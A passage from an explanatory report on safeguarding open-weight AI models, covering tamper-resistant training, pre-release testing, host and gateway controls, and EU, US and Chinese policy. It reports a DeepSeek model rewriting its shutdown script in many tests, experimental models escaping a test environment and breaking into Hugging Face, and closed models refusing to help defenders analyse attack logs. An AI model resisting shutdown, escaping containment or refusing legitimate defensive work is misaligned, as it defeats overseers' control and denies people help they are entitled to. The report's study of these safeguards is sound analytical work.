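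Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one form of filtering was also ineffective for a language model, GPT-OSS. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a failure was due to filtering itself or to how it was done.

Filters also leave in harmful documents that they fail to recognize. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters before release. It cites work in which this still succeeded when labels identified only half of the harmful examples. The developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users.

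### Training against tampering

Some developers of defences simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimize

H(A(θ)) + λ·G(θ)

where A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, H is how harmful its answers are, G is the original model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much ordinary performance counts. The method prepares a model only for attacks that resemble A, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

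Hossain and colleagues found that TAR, a defence of this kind, lowered Llama 3 8B's worst score for harmful answers from 0.88 to 0.76, but also cut its general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, which few customers would accept. They also applied seven defences to three models, and none of the resulting models withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. Casper and colleagues note that outside testers have found the best defences hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps, though researchers often claim their defences resist thousands of steps or examples.

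These methods may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate tampering. A defence called CRL reduced Llama 3 8B's average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did nothing against malicious tampering. In a much weaker attack, with short training and few harmful examples, a carefully tuned defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such an attack is closer to a company training on a dataset with some bad examples in it than to a determined attack.

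#### Suppression during pretraining

Starting earlier seems to work better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that actively pushes a model away from a subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An ordinary training step changes the weights to reduce the model's prediction error ℓ:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

Here η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on strongly medical documents,

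θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ)

with c, the strength of the suppression, set between 3 and 5. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. RMU in the table is a method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
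| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The largest model was about 20 times as resistant with suppression as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression also removed some knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the fine-tuning eventually undid every method.

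Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered after about 100,000 tokens of training, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, which takes far less training than learning enough facts to answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models are also small, and nobody has yet shown that suppression keeps its advantage in models as large as the leading open-weight ones.

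### Testing before release

Testing a model before release doesn't change its weights, but it can persuade a developer not to publish them. Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS, but OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better way to train the model.

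Few developers report testing whether their models' safeguards withstand tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned selecting data for safety, none mentioned training against tampering, and only GPT-OSS came with tampering tests. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

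Governments have begun to test leading open-weight models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, and NIST announced that they lagged behind American models in security and performance. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing software exploits. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

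The American models had their developers' outside filters switched on for these tests, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. The results fairly reflect what users of each model would encounter, but they don't show whose refusal training is better. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it didn't test versions with their safeguards removed.

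In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covered Moonshot's model shortly before the planned release of its weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive operations. The model's limited skill was more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20.

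Limited skill may not be a safeguard for long. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3, from August 2026, scored 54.4% on the exploit benchmark on which CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. The two tests may have used different setups, but the increase is large. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, added refusals and limited sensitive features to approved security partners. A delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but once the weights are public, Z.ai can't enforce the limits on private copies, and the added refusals are as vulnerable to fine-tuning as any others.

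These government evaluations cover the models as their developers released them. A company that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 can't assume that CAISI's results still apply, and would have to repeat the safety tests on its own version.

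## Safety measures outside the weights

Retraining can remove safeguards that a developer trained into a model, but other companies can still limit how people use it. A host can block requests, a fine-tuning service can test a model after training it, and an employer can decide which tools the model may use. None of them can cover all open-weight use, which the grid sorts by who runs the model and whether anyone has modified it.

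### Hosts and fine-tuning services

A company that hosts an open-weight model can screen requests and answers, suspend customers and stop offering the model. Screening can make a large difference. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model tried in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters on. Anyone who downloads the weights and adds no filters should expect a rate closer to 40%.

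Hosts can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects customers who query Claude in bulk to copy its abilities. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts this way and puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. A host of open-weight models could search for malware development in the same way. But if the 0.1% applied to individual requests, a host with 100 million harmless requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them.

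Anthropic warned that if only some companies defended against the copying, it would move to less protected services. This problem is worse for hosts of open-weight models because their competitors offer the same models, and customers can download the weights and run them on private servers or personal devices, where the host's rules don't apply.

Fine-tuning services handle the training data and usually the resulting weights, so they can check both. A service such as Tinker can reject a dataset full of harmful answers, but ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals. The clinical assistant made from Llama 3.2 3B lost many of its refusals after training on ordinary medical conversations. A service would have to test refusals before and after training to notice such a change.

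Menlo found that 91% of the developers who do post-training use outside partners, so a few services could test most new models that businesses customize before anyone deploys them. These services can't test models that companies or hobbyists train on their own hardware, and they aren't involved when people use unmodified models. They also can't monitor a model's use once the customer has downloaded its weights.

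### Gateways and hubs

A gateway can block a model for all its customers or for some of them, and large companies run private gateways partly for this control. Public gateways have less control because a customer can usually go straight to the host. They could also weaken a host's safeguards by accident if their software mistook a safety block for a failed request and resent the request to a second host. Gateways don't cover private servers, personal devices, or most customized models.

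A hub can delete a model or restrict who downloads it. Hugging Face, for example, lets developers require people to accept terms or wait for approval before downloading. These measures don't control copies that people have already made. Deleting a little-known fine-tune from the only site that carries it might stop most people from getting it, but deleting a DeepSeek release from one hub would achieve much less because other hubs and hosts also carry it. Hubs also have no access to models that companies retrain and keep private.

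### Cloud and chip suppliers

A cloud company that rents out GPUs knows who its customers are and how many hours they use. Because it can close their accounts, it has some control over self-hosted models on rented machines, while other hosts and gateways have no control over those models. But it normally doesn't know which model a customer runs or what the model does, and it has no control over hardware the customer owns.

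Governments use chip sales to influence which models developers can train. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced in July 2026 that the Senate's annual defence bill included Banks's measure to write President Trump's limits on exports of the most advanced AI chips into law. A coalition letter promoted by FDD Action (2026) called for stronger controls, and one of the group's directors said China gets around the existing ones through smuggling and remote cloud access. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that a White House official said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

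Chip controls do little about models that people already have. Some of these models can run on a single consumer graphics card, and no supplier could identify that purchase as a safety concern.

### Applications and the organizations that deploy them

The developer of an application decides what the model can do besides producing text. If a customer-service agent can draft refunds but a person has to approve them, that limit holds even if fine-tuning has stopped the model from refusing requests. Such limits work in every cell of the grid, except where someone runs a model without an application. An individual can also remove the limits from an open-source application on a personal computer.

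The organization that deploys a model can test it on real work, keep logs, restrict access and switch it off. It is the only one of these parties that can see inside a private server. Some organizations already have legal duties of this kind. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a US defence law that bars Chinese and Russian AI systems, including DeepSeek by name. The Defense Department can enforce this ban on its own networks, no matter who hosts the model.

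Organizations can only control models they know about, and many can't say which of their models are open-weight. Controls by the deploying organization are also useless if that organization wants to cause harm.

### How much use each measure reaches

The next table applies the worldwide estimate for late 2026 and the three scenarios for the end of 2028. It assumes a quarter of open-weight use is self-hosted, roughly the share estimated for modified use. Nobody has measured this share for unmodified models. For fine-tuning services, the table assumes that the 91% of developers who use partners also account for 91% of modified tokens. It keeps public gateways at OpenRouter's current 4%.

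| Who can act | Late 2026 | Closed models pull ahead | Standard open models do routine work | Companies train their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of closed models | 77% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Hosts of open-weight models | 17% | 10.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Hosts, modified models only | 3.5% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Fine-tuning services, before deployment | 4% | 3% | 5.5% | 16% |
| Public gateways | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
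| Hubs, at download only | Up to 23% | Up to 14% | Up to 50% | Up to 50% |
| Cloud and chip suppliers, without seeing content | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Applications and deploying organizations | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Self-hosted, so no outside host can act | 6% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-hosted, modified models only | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 4% |

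All figures are shares of the world's AI tokens, and the rows overlap. A high percentage means only that someone has the opportunity to act. A cloud company that supplies only the hardware may have less information about the requests it runs than a gateway that handles far fewer.

If standard open models take over routine work, developers of closed models lose 27 percentage points of AI use. Hosts gain about 20 of those points and private operators about 7, so most of the control that developers lose goes to hosts. But if half of open-weight use were self-hosted by then, hosts would gain only 8 points and private operators 19. In that case, neither the developer nor an outside host could monitor or stop a quarter of the world's AI use.

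Some developers, such as DeepSeek, host their own models, but modified models depend more on independent hosts, and that market may be very concentrated. Fireworks alone reports more "specialized" tokens than the worldwide estimate for modified models on all hosts. The two figures aren't quite consistent, but they suggest that one company's safety rules could cover most hosted use of modified models.

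### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' training and testing, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers who release the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, don't need an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Open-weight models with restrictive licences don't qualify for these exemptions.

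The exemption also ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K2.5, would cross the threshold only after about 52 trillion tokens. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to this class. Providers of these models must test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. A developer that publishes the weights may not learn of incidents on private servers, and so could not report them.

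The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

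Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the new model's provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company's own training must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model:

C_modification > C_original / 3

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

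Most fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, another company would have to continue ordinary training on about 3.3 trillion more to reach it. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses about 1/33,000 of that. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

Composer 2 may be one of the exceptions. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base did, or about nine times the threshold. If the Commission counted computing power the same way, Cursor would be a provider in the EU. Its documentation duties would cover only its own changes, but if Kimi K2.5 were classed as a model with systemic risk, Cursor would have to meet the full duties for such models.

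The threshold is a poor guide to whether a model keeps its safeguards after fine-tuning. The clinical assistant refused about a third fewer HarmBench requests after fine-tuning on only 8,000 conversations. A lower threshold would catch such cases, but it would also require paperwork for thousands of harmless adapters. Requiring a short refusal test before deployment would address the problem more directly than counting operations.

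Under the same guidelines, the provider of a model on a hub is whoever uploaded it, not the hub. The rules can also cover a model that is run privately, because a model counts as being on the EU market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. When a model is fine-tuned through an API, the Commission considers who controls the weights in deciding who modified the model.

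#### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. From December 2, the amended Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, including general-purpose systems without reasonable safeguards, according to Paul, Weiss's *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers that keep control of a system through a platform or website may need to track and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the corrective measures a provider must take depend partly on how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release.

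A deploying organization breaks the ban if it removes safeguards to make such images. The law therefore applies to private servers, although an authority would still have to find out what happened on them. The amendments also delayed the Act's broader duties for high-risk uses. According to an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

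### The US debate in summer 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to revive the idea of restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options short of a ban, such as limits on government purchases and official security warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use the labs' technology. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on weights that anyone can download.

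American companies quickly organized against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, has more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Fireworks AI and Hugging Face. Anthropic didn't sign it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics had accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition, and that Amodei denied the accusation. The government did not impose a ban, and Zhou found in October that it had not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List either.

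Lawmakers have focused on what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would cover models derived from a restricted Chinese model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote.

How a law treats derivatives could matter a great deal. A definition in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. It is unclear whether this includes a DeepSeek model that an American company has retrained. The Senate's wording would include such a model and could bar the Defense Department from using Composer 2. But officials would need to know where a product's weights came from, and model names and optional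 hub tags are weak evidence of that.

The US government has much more power over hosted closed models than over downloaded open-weight ones. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot couldn't disable downloaded copies of Kimi K3, even if the US and Chinese governments both ordered it to.

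A law requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that lawmakers should build free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

### China's rules

Chinese policy supports open models but doesn't guarantee that developers can always release them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping encouraging open source in July 2026, but notes that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. According to CNAS (2026), reporters revealed, also in July, that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The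 options included barring public release.

In October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on foreign servers, but not access through an API, website or app. A state-affiliated account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models, but is not doing so.

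If China ever used such controls to stop developers from releasing the weights of new models, foreign customers who wanted those models would have to send their requests to the Chinese developers, who could then monitor the use. American hosts such as Fireworks couldn't serve or retrain the new models. Customers who refuse to send data to China would have to keep using older weights or find a replacement.

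DeepSeek also now treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions, under a policy it published on December 3. Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, it will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. The separation reflects the fact that filters can protect a hosted model but not a downloaded one.

### Misuse by a small number of people

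Shares of use are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a single capable group with a modified model may be enough to cause a disaster. An attacker who processed a billion tokens in a month would account for about 0.000004% of the world's AI use in the combined estimate, too little for any survey or gateway to detect. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* similarly argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

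The objection is correct for risks that depend on availability. Suppose N groups have a dangerous model and want to misuse it, and each has an independent chance p of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 such groups and a 1% chance (p) for each, P is 63%. It stays at 63% if companies double their use of modified models to summarize support calls. It rises to 87% if 200 groups have the model, and also rises if a more capable model increases p. P therefore depends on what the best downloadable model can do, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and how many people would misuse it.

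Other risks grow with use. These mostly include wrong medical advice, biased decisions about job applicants and accidental leaks of customer data. If modified models make one serious unnoticed mistake per 10 billion tokens, an invented rate, the 1,195 trillion tokens in the estimate would contain about 120,000 such mistakes a month. The scenario where companies train their own models would have four times as many at the same total volume. Application limits and tests by fine-tuning services can reduce these harms, even though determined attackers can avoid both.

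Some harms fall between the two groups. Fraud needs a willing criminal, but criminals can run it at scale, so the damage grows with how much they use the models. Spending on ordinary customization could also make misuse easier by funding better training software and cheaper services. This effect is probably small compared with that of releasing a much more capable model, but it gives the share of use some relevance to deliberate misuse.

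### Limits on release

The case for limits on release is strongest for severe risks that depend on availability. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that nobody can recall released weights. Restrictions on hosts or deploying organizations can't solve this, so the developer's last reliable chance to act is when deciding whether to release. Withholding weights delays these risks for a limited time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

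Few advocates of limits want to ban all open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a model's openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Anthropic wants mandatory pre-release testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable ones. It concedes that such testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

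Supporters of open weights worry that a few companies will control everyone's access to AI. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), by Hrant Kostanyan of the open-weight developer Reflection, cites Menlo's estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American enterprises' API use. A fault or price rise at one of them could affect thousands of products. Mozilla compares this to one company's past attempt to control access to the web, and wants people to own AI models instead of renting them. Lambert and Brand make no policy recommendations in their report, but their organization, Interconnects AI, signed the open letter, as did Mozilla. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open models would favour closed developers at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

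Open weights don't automatically prevent concentration, since Fireworks may already host most use of modified models. But a customer who owns a retrained model can move it to another host, while Claude's customers can use Claude only through Anthropic and its partners. The argument from independence is therefore stronger than a count of companies would suggest.

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers were able to test how fine-tuning and tampering affect dozens of models because they had the weights. Kostanyan gives a more practical example from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading closed models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs looked like hacking, so the defenders used the open-weight GLM-5.2. One incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more overall, and developers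 of closed models could loosen restrictions for approved defenders. Anthropic worries that in biology an attacker could act quickly with widely available materials, while a defence might take years to produce.

Kostanyan suggests judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much new capability it gives people who would misuse it. This test is sensible when a similar model is already public, but it works less well over a long series of releases. If each of ten models were 10% more capable than the last, each step would look small, but the tenth would be 2.6 times as capable as the model before the series.

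Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories of Microsoft's letter sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They still agree on a fair amount. The signatories acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, and they support rigorous evaluation. Anthropic accepts that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. The harder disagreement is about what a developer should do after a worrying test result. A closed developer can still change course after release, but an open-weight developer has to decide before publishing the weights, when there may be none of the "real and demonstrated harms" that the signatories want protections to address.
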